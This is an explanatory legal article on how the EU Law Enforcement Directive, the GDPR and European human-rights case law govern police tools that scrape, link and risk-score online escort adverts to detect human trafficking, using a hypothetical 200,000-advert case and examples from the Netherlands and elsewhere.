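# Data-protection rules for automated criminal-investigation tools, with the EU Law Enforcement Directive

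## What do these tools do with personal data, and which laws apply?

Automated criminal-investigation tools are computer programs that collect, compare and rank information about people to help investigators decide where to look. In the European Union, the main data-protection law for this work is the Law Enforcement Directive (LED), formally *Directive (EU) 2016/680*. It covers personal data that police, prosecutors and similar bodies handle to prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute crime, or to carry out criminal penalties. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted on the same day in April 2016, covers most other uses of personal data by companies, universities and public bodies.

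Software that reads online escort adverts is a hard case for these laws because it collects data about thousands of people before anyone suspects any of them. Investigators use it to look for human trafficking, which roughly means recruiting, moving or harbouring people by force, deception or abuse of their vulnerability in order to exploit them. Traffickers advertise some of their victims on the same websites that independent sex workers use. *Online and technology-facilitated trafficking in human beings* (Campana, 2022), a study for the Council of Europe with replies from 40 states, reported that there are often too many adverts to search by hand. Some police forces therefore use web-scraping tools, which copy information from websites automatically.

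Many of the tools come from the United States, and suppliers have exported some to the United Kingdom and Ireland, according to Lannier's *Using US Artificial Intelligence to Fight Human Trafficking in Europe* (2023). The Dutch police built their own crawler, a program that visits web pages and copies them, after a trial with a commercial supplier produced nothing they could use. The Dutch state secretary for justice reported this in a letter to the lower house of parliament (the Tweede Kamer's *Versteviging van het fundament onder de opsporing en vervolging van mensenhandelaren* (2020)). By December 2023 the police were using the crawler in trafficking investigations where they could, mainly to get a suitable legal question before a judge, according to a later letter (the Tweede Kamer's *Mensenhandel* (2023)).

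### From web page to officer

In *Linking Multi-Site Sex Ad Data at the Individual Level*, Freeman, Bott and colleagues (2025) describe step by step a tool they developed at the University of Alabama. They write a separate scraper for each website. Each scraper collects all the text and images of new adverts and downloads every image not already stored.

The software then extracts the parts it can compare. One database holds the advert's heading, site, date, target city and contact details, along with a code for each photograph called a perceptual hash. The software computes this hash from what the picture looks like, so it can still match a copy that someone has cropped or filtered. A second database holds any other details the site offers, such as hair and eye colour, rates, touring schedules and client reviews. The tool therefore already contains data about the person in the photographs,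 whoever posted the advert (often someone else) and clients.

The software then treats each text, photo code and phone number as a point and draws a line between points that occur in the same advert. Suppose advert 1 shares a phone number with advert 2, and advert 2 shares two photographs with advert 3. The software attributes all three to one poster, although adverts 1 and 3 have nothing in common. If somebody copies a stranger's photograph, or hundreds of people write "Available Now", these overlaps can join unrelated posters into one large cluster. Freeman and colleagues break up such clusters with a model that estimates, for each linked pair of texts, the probability that the same user wrote both. They cut the links that fall below a chosen threshold, which is 0.5 in their worked example. A higher threshold would keep more strangers out of each other's files, but it would also split more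 individual posters' adverts between separate files.

Researchers favour phone numbers for this task partly because police already hold information about suspicious numbers, but people change their numbers, as the review *Combatting Human Trafficking in the Cyberspace* (2023) points out. This is why there is interest in models that link adverts by style. *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning* (Saxena, 2026), a doctoral thesis at Maastricht University, links escort adverts by writing style and the look of their photographs, using phone numbers as a stand-in for the poster's identity. Such a model produces information that the poster never provided, and it can still link their adverts after they change their phone number.

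Some tools give each advert a risk score, which ranks it by the estimated likelihood of crime. Whether or not it is accurate, the score is new information about a person. *Improving Reliability of Human Trafficking Alerts in Airports* (2025) describes one scoring method that became part of Memex, a US search platform with more than 100 million indexed adverts and, according to the paper, over 200 law-enforcement agencies as users. Scores can be based on indirect evidence. *The Traffickers' Pitch* (2026) labelled a job advert "risky" if its phone number also appeared on an escort website, and acknowledged that this does not observe trafficking itself. In a speech in Malta, Lannier (2025) criticised tools that flag an advert by default because of the sexual services it offers, such as BDSM. Kjellgren (2023), writing about British policing, warned that uncritical use of such methods tends to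 mark sex workers, especially migrants, as possible victims.

Combining adverts with police records brings in data about more people. Campana reported advice that investigators should not rely too heavily on lists of warning signs in adverts, and should combine them with intelligence and police records. According to the 2020 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch police already search every entry their officers make for signs of trafficking, so that a case first registered as a drugs offence can reach the trafficking specialists. A force that checked phone numbers from adverts against records like these would also process data about witnesses, past suspects and people who once called the police for help.

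An officer finally receives a list, which in the Alabama version shows who has recently advertised in a region, how often, and under which contact details. A second sheet adds photographs, texts and a map of the person's movements from month to month. The lists go to charities as well as police, and Freeman and colleagues credit them with helping to identify more than 60 potential victims. Copied adverts can also become evidence. In 2022 Dutch prosecutors used three adverts from the police crawler against a 28-year-old man on trial for making a 16-year-old girl work in prostitution; questioning the website's administrator had not turned them up, according to a prosecution-service news item in RENATE's *Dutch Public Prosecutor presents evidence gathered through web crawling*.

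The consequences for people on the list vary widely. A recognised victim may get a residence permit and compensation, but Lannier gave the example of Chinese masseuses in Paris whom the authorities labelled as victims and then sent home. *Our Data, Our Choice!*, a sex workers' campaign page from PIC Amsterdam, blames the harvesting of adverts for raids and evictions, and warns migrants of detention and deportation. This is a campaigner's account, but it explains why people who have committed no crime care who copies their adverts.

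### An invented case: 200,000 adverts

A hypothetical police unit in an EU state, with no particular suspect, copies 200,000 escort adverts from public websites. It links those placed by the same poster, scores them for signs of trafficking, compares them with police files and sends the highest-scoring ones to officers.

| Step | Personal data that the unit uses or creates | People whom the data concern |
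|---|---|---|
| Copying | Advert texts, photographs, reviews | People in the adverts, posters, clients, bystanders in photographs |
| Extracting | Names and aliases, phone numbers, places, photo codes | The same people, now searchable one by one |
| Linking | An inferred common poster, a travel pattern | Independent sex workers, victims, agencies, exploiters, owners of stolen photographs |
| Scoring | An estimate that an advert involves trafficking | The person in the advert as possible victim, the poster as possible offender |
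| Joining to police files | Matches with identities and earlier reports | Suspects, convicted people, witnesses, people who reported crimes |
| Passing on | A ranked list with contact details | The people behind the highest-scoring adverts |

Article 6 of the LED requires police to distinguish, as far as possible, between groups such as suspects, convicted people, victims, and witnesses or associates. An independent sex worker who is neither a suspect nor a victim doesn't fit easily into any of these groups. The list is open-ended, so a police force can add a category for people like her, which would probably be the largest in this case.

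### Personal data, processing and the controller

Under Article 3 of the LED, personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. The data need not include the person's real name. Under Recital 21, in the directive's preamble, whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that the police or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to single them out, given the cost, the time and the available technology. An alias with a working phone number is clearly personal data, since police can often trace the number. A photo code is too, if it leads back to someone's photograph. A risk score is personal data once it relates to an identifiable person, and calculating it will normally be profiling, which is automated processing that evaluates or predicts something about a person.

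Processing covers almost anything done with data, including collecting, storing, consulting, combining and erasing them. The invented unit therefore starts processing personal data when it copies the first page, even though the advert was public and no officer has yet looked at the copy.

The controller is the competent authority that decides, alone or with others, why and how to process the data. Here that is the police force, which remains the controller even when it buys the software from a supplier. A company that runs the tool on the force's instructions is a processor.

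A competent authority is a public authority responsible for preventing, investigating, detecting or prosecuting criminal offences, or for carrying out criminal penalties. These tasks include protecting against threats to public security. A private or other body also counts if national law has given it public powers for these purposes.

### Which law: two questions

The LED applies only when a competent authority processes the data for one of the criminal-law purposes just listed. Otherwise, the GDPR usually applies.

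The hypothetical unit meets both conditions. It has no suspect and does not know whether any given advert involves a crime, but recital 12 of the LED expressly includes police work that begins without that knowledge. The GDPR applies when the same force runs its payroll. It would also apply if the force gave the adverts to health researchers studying sex work, and the force would need a law authorising that new use.

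Data often move from the scope of one law to the other. The GDPR applies to the customer records of the website that hosts the adverts, but if the website gives some of them to the police, the LED applies to how the police use them. When the unit sends a list to a victims' charity to further an investigation, the LED governs the sending and the GDPR governs what the charity then does with the list (LED, recital 34). The GDPR also generally applies to universities and software companies when they use data for their own purposes, such as improving a product.

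It is harder to tell which law applies to municipalities. PIC Amsterdam says that Dutch municipalities, too, collect data from sex workers' adverts. A municipality that checks business licences is not investigating crime, so the GDPR would ordinarily apply, unless national law has entrusted it with criminal enforcement and it is using those powers. The underlying offences also differ between countries. Lannier contrasts the Netherlands and Germany, which regulate sex work, with Romania, which prohibits it, and France, which penalises clients. The same client review might point to an offence in Paris but to nothing unlawful in Berlin. "Criminal offence" in the LED also has its own meaning in EU law, which the Court of Justice of the European Union interprets, so national labels do not settle whether the LED applies.

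Neither law covers everything. National-security work lies outside both, and EU agencies such as Europol have separate rules.

### National law, and the rights behind it

A regulation such as the GDPR applies directly in every member state, whereas a directive such as the LED requires each state to pass its own laws to achieve a set result. This is why so many articles of the LED begin "Member States shall provide". States had until May 2018 to pass these laws. An officer in the invented unit would look first to the national police-data statute and the code of criminal procedure, and a lawyer would then check both against the LED. In the Netherlands, a national decree on police data governs what the police may share with CoMensha, an organisation that works with trafficking victims, according to the 2023 letter to the Tweede Kamer. States may give people stronger protection than the LED does,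 but not weaker. National courts must interpret their own law in line with the directive as far as they can, and they must follow the Court of Justice on what the directive means. If a state has transposed the directive badly, a person can often rely on a sufficiently clear provision of the LED directly against the police.

Two human-rights texts stand above the directive. In the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, Article 7 protects private and family life, home and communications, and Article 8 separately protects personal data. Article 52 allows a state to limit these rights, but only by law, without destroying their essence, and only as far as is necessary and proportionate to serve a genuine public interest or protect the rights of others. Fighting trafficking is plainly such an interest, so the dispute over the 200,000 adverts would be about the quality of the law and proportionality.

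Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights likewise protects private life. Any interference must be in accordance with the law and necessary in a democratic society for an aim such as preventing crime. The Convention is a treaty of the Council of Europe, which is larger than the EU and separate from it, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies it. Under Article 52 of the Charter, a Charter right that corresponds to a Convention right must give at least the same protection.

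The LED turns these rights into working rules, and the core of them is in Article 4:

- Lawfulness and fairness: police process data lawfully, which includes having a legal basis, and fairly.
- Purpose limitation: they collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and do nothing incompatible with those purposes.
- Data minimisation: the data are adequate, relevant and not excessive for the purpose.
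- Accuracy: police keep data correct and, where necessary, up to date, and take every reasonable step to erase or rectify errors without delay.
- Storage limitation: they keep data that identify people no longer than the purpose makes necessary.
- Security: they protect data against unauthorised use, loss and damage.
- Accountability: the controller is responsible for all of this and must be able to demonstrate it.

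Lannier objects that transparency is missing from the directive's principles. Article 4 omits it, but recital 26 mentions it, and Articles 13 and 14 give people rights to information and access. States may restrict these rights to protect an investigation. A sex worker whose advert is among the 200,000 might find out only if she asks, and her request might be refused.

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies alongside these data-protection rules. It bans some uses of artificial intelligence and sets duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Lannier expects it to be of limited use in regulating tools for investigating trafficking, because some won't be classed as high-risk and the human-rights provisions for the rest are thin.

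## What legal basis do police need to collect and analyse online adverts?

The invented unit needs a legal basis before it copies any adverts. Under Article 8 of the LED, a competent authority may process data only if it needs the data for one of its criminal-law tasks and the processing is based on EU or national law. Fighting trafficking is clearly such a task. Lawyers disagree mainly about how specific a national law must be before a force may copy a whole website.

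Article 8 requires national law to state at least which personal data police may process, along with both the objectives and the purposes of doing so. The directive doesn't define the difference between an objective and a purpose. One workable reading is that the objective is the general aim, such as detecting trafficking, and the purpose is the particular use, such as finding adverts posted by the same person.

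Under recital 33, the law need not be an act of parliament unless the country's constitution requires one, so a government decree can be enough. But the law must be clear, precise and foreseeable in how it applies. Anyone should be able to find out from the published rules when police may copy adverts, and whose, though a trafficker is not entitled to know when police will copy his. The recital adds two items to the list in Article 8: procedures that keep the data intact and confidential, and procedures for destroying them. Recitals guide courts in reading the articles but create no duties of their own, so a force could argue that a law without a destruction procedure still satisfies Article 8. The argument is weak, because the recital describes these procedures as guarantees against abuse, and both European courts require such guarantees.

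Police must show that processing is necessary even when a well-drafted law authorises it. Article 8 allows processing only "to the extent" that the task requires it, so a statute on copying adverts would not justify keeping every client review on the same page.

### Why consent is not enough

Consent is a legal ground for processing personal data under the GDPR, but not under Article 8 of the LED. According to recital 35, this is because police can order people to comply, and a person under such an order has no free choice. Under recital 37, even explicit consent cannot by itself be the legal ground for using sensitive data. A state may still pass a law under which a person consents to something, such as a DNA test or an electronic tag. That law is then the legal basis, with the person's consent as an extra protection.

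Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, Le Querrec and colleagues, in *Shadow evaluation report of the Law Enforcement Directive (2016/680) implementation* (2026), found that police law in Hamburg allows voluntary consent as a legal basis and that Greek law allows it for sensitive data. They regard both rules as contrary to the LED. Hamburg's rule could be defended on the ground that recital 35 concerns people whom the police can order to comply, not witnesses who volunteer information. But Article 8 requires a basis in law whether or not the person was free to refuse.

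The people in online adverts have usually not consented to police use of their data. A woman who publishes her phone number to find clients has not agreed to let police store it, link it to her other adverts or score her. If a trafficker wrote the advert, she may not have chosen to publish it.

### Does it matter that the adverts are public?

The LED has no general exemption for public data, although police can read what everyone else can read, and it would be odd if traffickers could shield adverts they had published to attract customers. Only Article 10 expressly makes publication relevant. It lets police use sensitive data that people have manifestly made public themselves, but the stricter test for sensitive data still applies.

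The European Court of Human Rights has considered in several cases whether the right to private life can protect public information. In *Rotaru v. Romania* (2000), the Romanian intelligence service held a file on Aurel Rotaru's student politics, including some information that was about fifty years old and some that was false. The government argued that he had given up his anonymity by entering politics and publishing pamphlets. The Court disagreed, holding that public information can fall within private life when the authorities systematically collect it and store it in files. Romania lost because its law did not define what the service could record, about whom, in which circumstances and by what procedure, or how long it could keep the information. Recital 33 of the LED addresses many of the same points.

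*Segerstedt-Wiberg and Others v. Sweden* (2006) concerned security-police files on five people, which drew partly on newspapers and public events. The Court again found an interference with private life. It accepted that Swedish law gave a clear enough basis for the files, but held that storing them still violated the Convention for four of the five people because it was disproportionate. For example, the police had no good reason to keep, decades later, a note that one man had attended a political meeting in Warsaw in 1967.

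*Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) is the closest case to website monitoring. Moscow police found and took screenshots of pictures on a public Telegram channel that showed Nikolay Glukhin in the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a protester. The Court accepted that they had used facial recognition to identify him and later to find him in the metro. It treated this use of public images as an interference and strongly doubted that Russian law was precise enough. It found a violation because the measures were unnecessary against a man who had protested peacefully and endangered nobody.

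All three cases involved political activity, which the Court protects strongly, and none involved bulk copying in search of a serious crime. A government defending an advert crawler would have a much better case on necessity than Russia had. But it would still need a legal basis, even though the adverts were public. The Court's concern is with systematic collection and storage, so the same reasoning does not cover an officer who reads one advert without saving it.

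### A general clause or a specific statute

Police laws commonly contain a general clause that describes police tasks in broad terms, and there are good arguments for relying on it. Websites and software change faster than legislation, so a statute that named one technique would soon be out of date. Article 8 of the Directive requires the law to specify the objectives, data and purposes of processing, but not the tools. In *Uzun v. Germany* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that police could track a bombing suspect by GPS under a provision on "other special technical means" of surveillance, which did not mention GPS. And if an officer can search adverts by hand under the general clause, the officer arguably needs no further legal basis to run the same searches faster with a program.

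The first argument for a specific statute is that the police suspect almost none of the people behind the 200,000 adverts, and few of those people will ever learn that a copy exists. A clause that lets police do whatever their tasks require does not limit what data they may collect or whose, which was the fault in Romanian law. The German provision in *Uzun* did not specify the technology, but it covered only offences of considerable gravity. The comparison with a hand search is also limited, because no officer could work out a travel pattern for everyone who advertises. According to Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues, the European Commission considers a national law that merely repeats Article 8 an insufficient basis for a specific processing operation. The Commission did not say how much more detail the law must contain.

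German law requires more precise provisions for more intrusive police measures. Courts judge intrusiveness partly by how personal the data are and whether people know about the processing. In Hamburg, Section 11 of the law on police data processing is a general clause for processing that does not significantly affect people's rights. Dragnet searches, automatic number-plate recognition and data mining with AI need more specific provisions. Even a specific provision can be unconstitutional. In 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the rules on police analysis software in Hamburg and Hesse because they set too low a threshold for using it.

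This sliding scale is probably also the best reading of the LED, because recital 33 refers to the case law of the two European courts, which both expect more precise rules for more serious interferences. On that reading, an officer who looks up a phone number after a tip can rely on the general clause, but a force that copies every advert on a website probably can't.

France shows that a legislature can regulate web scraping without naming a particular program, which is evidence against any police claim that no parliament could write a workable law. Its Finance Act for 2020 let the tax and customs authorities collect and analyse freely accessible content from online platforms in a three-year trial. The act listed the offences they could look for and ruled out facial recognition. The Constitutional Council accepted most of the scheme but struck out its use against people who had ignored a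 formal reminder to file a tax return, because the tax office already knew who they were.

### The Dutch crawler for sex adverts

The Dutch police built their crawler for sex adverts without a specific statute. In her 2020 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the state secretary for justice acknowledged that the Code of Criminal Procedure had no power expressly meant for gathering information this way. At the time, specialists searched suspicious websites by hand and collected more only when they had concrete signs of trafficking. Police and prosecutors treated the crawler as an innovation project that would also explore the legal questions. They had to weigh the law each time they used the crawler, and to avoid excessive collection and needless intrusion on people unconnected to a crime. The state secretary warned that different interpretations of the existing law might coexist, and she expected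 judges to clarify it case by case.

Dutch courts accept that Article 3 of the Police Act 2012, which describes police tasks in general terms, allows investigative steps that intrude only slightly on private life. Whether a crawler stays within that limit depends on how the police set it up. No judge had ruled on the question by 2021. According to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2021), police and prosecutors had found it hard to turn the crawler's results into a trafficking investigation that raised a suitable legal question.

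Another weakness of waiting for case law is that a trial focuses on the adverts that matter to the defendant, such as the three crawled adverts prosecutors used in the 2022 trial. The thousands that led nowhere may never come before a judge. Hirsch Ballin and Oerlemans (2023), in *Datagedreven opsporing verzet de bakens in het toezicht op strafvorderlijk optreden*, describe a similar problem in data-driven investigation generally. Authorities also use investigative powers to disrupt criminal networks or produce intelligence, and they argue that criminal procedure needs rules suited to those aims as well.

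The Netherlands has since legislated. The 2020 letter announced an Article 2.8.8 on the systematic copying of personal data from publicly accessible sources. A planned Article 2.9.1 would also let police use the method in an exploratory inquiry. The draft of Book 2 published by Rijksoverheid (2020) defined copying as taking a copy of data from an external source, which easily covers a crawler. The Dutch Senate adopted Books 1 to 8 of the new Code on 24 February 2026, with a target start date of 1 April 2029, according to the Politieacademie's *One step closer to the introduction of the new Code*. That date may slip because the computer systems might not be ready. Even if it holds, police will have worked without an express power for more than eight years after the state secretary told parliament about the gap.

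Some of the detail will be in secondary rules. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's draft *Besluit heimelijke bevoegdheden*, a decree on covert powers, rests partly on the third paragraph of Article 2.8.8. Recital 33 of the Directive allows this if the decree is public and precise.

An express power to copy adverts would leave open whether police may also link and score them. The Dutch supervisory authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has criticised the new Code for lacking rules on analysing large datasets, the trade publication Computable reported. The authority also saw risks for people who are not suspects but whose data incidentally end up in police systems.

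Dutch municipalities have had a similar problem under the GDPR. According to a 2021 motion in the Tweede Kamer, they could no longer process sex workers' personal data, which hindered their supervision of the sector. The motion called for an express legal basis, so its supporters evidently did not think the municipalities' general supervisory task was enough.

Elsewhere in Europe, some states told Campana that legal limits on web crawlers made trafficking harder to detect. States rated inadequate legislation 61 out of 100 as an obstacle to investigations, compared with 80 for encryption, but the legislation score covers much more than limits on crawlers. Campana recommended that countries consider changing their laws to allow online patrols and covert online investigations, and said that the tools must respect the rule of law.

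### Five national laws compared

The 2026 study by Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues is the broadest recent comparison of how states apply Article 8. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil-society organisations, commissioned it to influence the Commission's review of the LED. Researchers in Bulgaria, France, Germany, Greece and Slovenia answered the same questions, including how far their country had changed its laws to meet Article 8. They worked mainly from statutes, court rulings, official reports and press coverage. Some also filed freedom-of-information requests, with limited success. The German research covers Hamburg because police law differs between states.

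| State | Where police find their legal basis | What EDRi criticises |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | A police act that allows all "necessary" categories of data | The act does not define the categories or link them to clear purposes |
| France | National and local decrees and orders | Local orders are hard to find and often appear late |
| Germany (Hamburg) | A general clause for minor interferences, specific rules for serious ones | The law also accepts consent as a basis |
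| Greece | Mostly general provisions, plus one detailed decree on cameras in public places | Police have not published their decisions to use the cameras, as the decree requires |
| Slovenia | A data-protection act that refers to other laws, such as the Criminal Procedure Act | The reference leaves open how detailed those other laws must be |

Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues conclude that none of the five states has a legal basis detailed enough for police "big data" processing. For instance, the law lets Slovenian police run automated searches of fingerprints, photographs and DNA profiles for a specific investigation, but no provision covers large-scale analysis.

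Most of the research dates from 2023 and 2024, so some national rules may have changed. EDRi campaigns against police surveillance, and its members bring court cases under the LED. The summary report gives EDRi's views rather than those of the national researchers. In it, EDRi asks the Commission to take legal action against states that merely repeat Article 8, and says it wants police to stop running pilot projects without a proper legal basis.

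However, public authorities support several of the criticisms. An Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, had already noted that Bulgarian law lacked clearly defined purposes. The Slovenian supervisory authority found that some police and judicial processing lacked a sufficient basis, and the Greek authority reached a similar conclusion about handheld devices that recognise faces and fingerprints. The study is therefore good evidence that weak legal bases exist, but it covers only five of the EU's 27 members, so it cannot show how common they are across the EU.

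The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national supervisory authorities, stated more generally in January 2026 that police use of AI and big-data tools must be necessary and proportionate and have adequate safeguards. It described the recent court rulings on the LED as only the beginning of a gradual clarification.

### Phone data and prior review: the *Landeck* case

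The most useful of those rulings for this question is *Bezirkshauptmannschaft Landeck* (C-548/21). Austrian customs officers had found 85 grams of cannabis in a parcel addressed to a man known as CG. Police seized his phone and tried to unlock it without permission from a prosecutor or a judge. The attempts failed, and police did not record them in the case file or tell him about them.

The Court of Justice ruled in October 2024 that even a failed attempt to reach the data falls under the LED. It did not limit access to serious crime, since that would leave too many other offences unpunished. But national law must meet three conditions:

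- It defines the nature or categories of the offences precisely enough.
- It ensures that access is proportionate.
- Except in justified urgent cases, a court or an independent administrative body reviews the request before police gain access.

Police must also tell the person the grounds for the authorisation once this can no longer endanger the investigation.

The duty to define the offences applies to adverts with little change. The Court derived it from Article 52 of the Charter, which requires the law itself to set the limits of any interference with rights. A statute that let police crawl websites "to fight crime" would be hard to defend after *Landeck*, but one that named trafficking would meet this condition.

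The requirement for prior review less clearly applies to adverts. The Court required it for phone searches because a phone can hold messages, photographs, locations and browsing history, which together allow very precise conclusions about someone's private life. A single advert reveals far less, and its author meant strangers to read it. On this reasoning, an officer does not need a judge's permission to save one.

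However, the invented unit also links adverts and matches them with police files, so it may know a woman's real name, the cities she worked in each month, what clients wrote about her and whether she once called the police. Such a profile starts to resemble the contents of a phone, and the unit would hold profiles on thousands of people. The case for prior review is therefore strongest when police identify and profile people they do not suspect. This argument extends *Landeck* beyond its facts, and a government could reasonably reply that the Court was concerned with private devices.

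In a phone case, the reviewing judge can weigh one suspect and one offence. With 200,000 adverts there is no individual suspicion, so an independent body would have to examine the project itself: which websites and data it covers, how long the police keep the data, and which scores lead an officer to open a file. Such approval could become a formality. A second review before police identify someone who isn't a suspect would reduce that risk, but it would also delay cases where a victim may be in danger. The exception for urgent cases would help limit that delay.

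If *Landeck* applies, the Dutch arrangement of 2020 would not be enough, because police and prosecutors themselves weighed each use of the crawler. In *Prokuratuur* (2021), a case on telephone records, the Court of Justice held that a prosecutor who directs the investigation is not an independent reviewer. Dutch prosecutors now need written authorisation from an investigating judge for almost every phone search.

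### The legal basis for the 200,000 adverts

Suppose the invented unit's country has only a general clause on police tasks and a data-protection act that repeats Article 8. An officer could read adverts, follow up a tip and save the few relevant ones, but the unit could not safely copy all 200,000, because it would be relying on a law that does not specify which data it may take from people it does not suspect. Calling the project a pilot would not help, since Article 8 has no exception for trials with real data. Article 8 would also apply if the unit bought the same adverts from a data broker.

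A more secure basis would be a statute, or a published decree under one, that contained at least the following:

- the objective, for example detecting trafficking for sexual exploitation;
- the data, for example texts, contact details and photographs from public escort websites, with a decision on whether client reviews are included;
- the purposes, with copying, linking, scoring and comparison with named police databases each mentioned;
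- the body that approves the project, and the point at which police need separate approval to identify someone;
- security measures and dates for deletion.

Data that reveal someone's sex life or ethnicity would also have to pass the LED's stricter test. The unit would then check each step against the statute. If the statute covered copying and linking adverts but did not mention scoring them, officers could use the linked adverts, but the unit would have to keep scoring switched off until the legislature authorised it. Sending the list to a victims' charity would also need a rule that allows it.

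## Can data gathered for one investigation be used in another?

Police can often use data from one investigation in another, but the principle of purpose limitation requires them to justify the second use separately. European legislators adopted early versions of this principle in the 1970s, when governments were planning large central databases about their citizens. They wanted to prevent officials from combining all the information the state held about a person. The invented unit's software also combines information, though on a smaller scale, and is most useful when it connects an advert with information police gathered for another reason.

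### The rule, step by step

The European Union set out the rule for police in Articles 4 and 9 of the LED. An officer who wants to reuse data can work through them in this order:

1. Identify the original purpose. Under Article 4(1)(b), police must collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, so the unit has to decide what it wants the adverts for before it copies them.
2. Check whether the new purpose also falls within criminal law. If so, Article 4(2) permits the reuse if EU or national law authorises the controller to process such data for the new purpose, and if the processing is necessary and proportionate to that purpose.
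3. If the new purpose lies outside criminal law, Article 9(1) forbids the reuse unless EU or national law authorises it. The GDPR then applies, except in fields outside EU law such as national security.

Article 4(2) applies whether the same force or another authority reuses the data. If the law attaches special conditions to the data, Article 9(3) requires the sender to tell the recipient about them.

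Under the GDPR, by contrast, a company that has neither consent nor a law permitting the new use must apply the compatibility test in Article 6(4). The company must consider the link between the old and new purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the possible consequences for the person, and safeguards such as encryption. If an escort website wanted to sell its advertisers' phone numbers to a lender, the sale would almost certainly fail the test, because the purposes have little in common, the data reveal sex work, and the advertisers would not expect the sale.

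The LED contains no such list. A police officer asks whether the law allows the new use and whether the investigation needs it. The expectations of the woman in the advert matter only as part of proportionality. Article 4(1)(b) prohibits "incompatible" processing, but this does not appear to add another test, because recital 29 measures incompatibility against the criminal-law purposes as a whole and the Court of Justice (CJEU) has applied only the two conditions in Article 4(2).

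### The victim who became a defendant

The CJEU considered this question in *Inspektor v Inspektorata kam Visshia sadeben savet* (C-180/21, 2022). In 2013 prosecutors in the Bulgarian town of Petrich opened a case against an unknown person after an incident in a bar. A man, VS, took part in the proceedings as a victim. In 2018 the prosecutor formally accused everyone involved, including VS.

VS also sued the prosecutor's office for damages because the case had taken too long. To defend itself, the office asked to submit files it had compiled in 2016 while checking separate complaints about him, which had never led to a prosecution. It wanted to show that those checks, not the long bar case, had caused the health problems he was claiming for. VS complained to the body that supervises data protection in the Bulgarian judiciary. He objected to being prosecuted with data collected about him as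 a victim, and to the use of the 2016 files in the civil case. The supervisor rejected his complaint, and the Bulgarian court that heard his appeal referred questions to the EU Court of Justice.

The Court held that prosecution was a new purpose. Article 1 of the LED lists prevention, detection, investigation and prosecution separately, and the Court treated each as specific and distinct. Investigators have to gather anything potentially relevant before they know what happened, whereas a prosecutor needs evidence strong enough to prove a charge. Some data needed for an investigation will therefore be unnecessary at trial, where its use can have much more serious consequences for the person.

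Moving from investigation to prosecution would have changed the purpose for any defendant, so the answer did not depend on VS's earlier status as a victim. His change of status mattered for the separate duty in Article 6 to distinguish suspects from victims. The Court did not decide whether the prosecution had used his data lawfully, but left the Bulgarian court to check whether national law authorised the use and whether the use was necessary and proportionate.

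The GDPR applied to the use of the 2016 files because defending the state against a damages claim is not a criminal-law task. The prosecutor's office could justify the use as a task in the public interest if national law gave it that task, but in principle it could not rely on the "legitimate interests" ground that companies often use. The Bulgarian court also had to check that the office disclosed no more than it needed and that VS could respond effectively.

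*The judgment of the CJEU in Inspektor* (Bonetto, 2024) calls the ruling an important milestone for data protection in criminal law enforcement. The ruling is particularly relevant to trafficking, where the same person can be both a victim and an offender. Suppose the invented unit identifies a woman as a possible victim, collects her adverts and travel pattern, and later learns that she also placed adverts for two other women. Prosecutors may use the data against her if they meet the conditions of Article 4(2). They might need the adverts she placed for the other women, but probably not her own client reviews.

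This protection requires only a fresh assessment and does not prevent a victim's data from being used against her. The EU's anti-trafficking directive also requires states to let their authorities decline to prosecute victims for crimes that traffickers compelled them to commit. If police obtained a victim's help by assuring her that they saw her only as a victim, she could also argue that the later use of her data was unfair under Article 4(1)(a), a point the Court did not consider.

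### How precise must the purpose be?

"Fighting crime" is too vague to serve as the purpose for which data is collected. If it were enough, every police use would match the original purpose, and Article 4(2), which governs use for a different purpose, would almost never apply. In C-205/21 (2023), a case about fingerprints and DNA, the Court of Justice held that overly general purposes make it impossible to judge whether processing is strictly necessary. That judgment concerned sensitive data, but the reasoning also makes sense for less sensitive data, such as a phone number.

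A single case file is the most precise purpose, and it suits an investigation with a known suspect. The invented unit has no known suspect, so it could not work if the law required one. "Trafficking" names an offence but leaves open what the police intend to do about it. A safer statement would be "detecting trafficking for sexual exploitation by finding escort adverts with the same poster". A supervisor could then see which data the unit needs and notice if the purpose later changed.

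The wording of the purpose also affects when the unit needs a new justification. A second trafficking inquiry might fall within the original purpose if the unit collected the adverts to detect trafficking on escort sites, but it would be a reuse if the unit collected them for one named case. Police therefore have an incentive to state purposes broadly, which is a good reason for national law, rather than the unit, to set the outer limits.

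Using data from a trafficking investigation in a drugs investigation is best treated as processing for a new purpose. In C-180/21, the Court said that Article 4(2) also covers reuse for a different offence, and cited recital 27, on the need for police to understand criminal activity and link offences. But the Court did not say how different two investigations must be before the purpose changes. *The principle of purpose limitation in data-driven policing*, a paper on how states could apply the rule, finds that the principle's meaning in criminal investigations is not clearly defined.

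### Is the rule compatible with big-data policing?

De Hert and Sajfert (2021), in *The fundamental right to personal data protection in criminal investigations and proceedings*, argue that police can use analytical software and still respect purpose limitation. Some lawyers doubt this because such software often finds connections that nobody was looking for. The LED covers only competent authorities with criminal-law purposes, so in their view its legislators could choose a simpler and more flexible rule than the GDPR's. Police may gather data from companies or the open web and reuse them within criminal justice, as long as each use is authorised by law, necessary and proportionate. The rule still excludes collection without a legal basis, secret or unspecified purposes, and cooperation with companies that clearly violate the GDPR.

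Catherine Jasserand, a legal scholar who reads the principle more strictly, objects that the LED has no compatibility test for data that a company collected and police later obtained. De Hert and Sajfert reply that the company needs a ground under the GDPR to disclose the data, and that the police then begin a new collection under the LED.

That explains which law applies, but it doesn't fully answer Jasserand's concern. If the police start afresh, nobody has to compare their purpose with the reason the person originally gave the information. The gap is wider when the police use a crawler, because they copy the pages themselves and the website makes no disclosure that could be assessed under the GDPR. A woman's expectation that only clients would use her number is then considered only when someone assesses proportionality.

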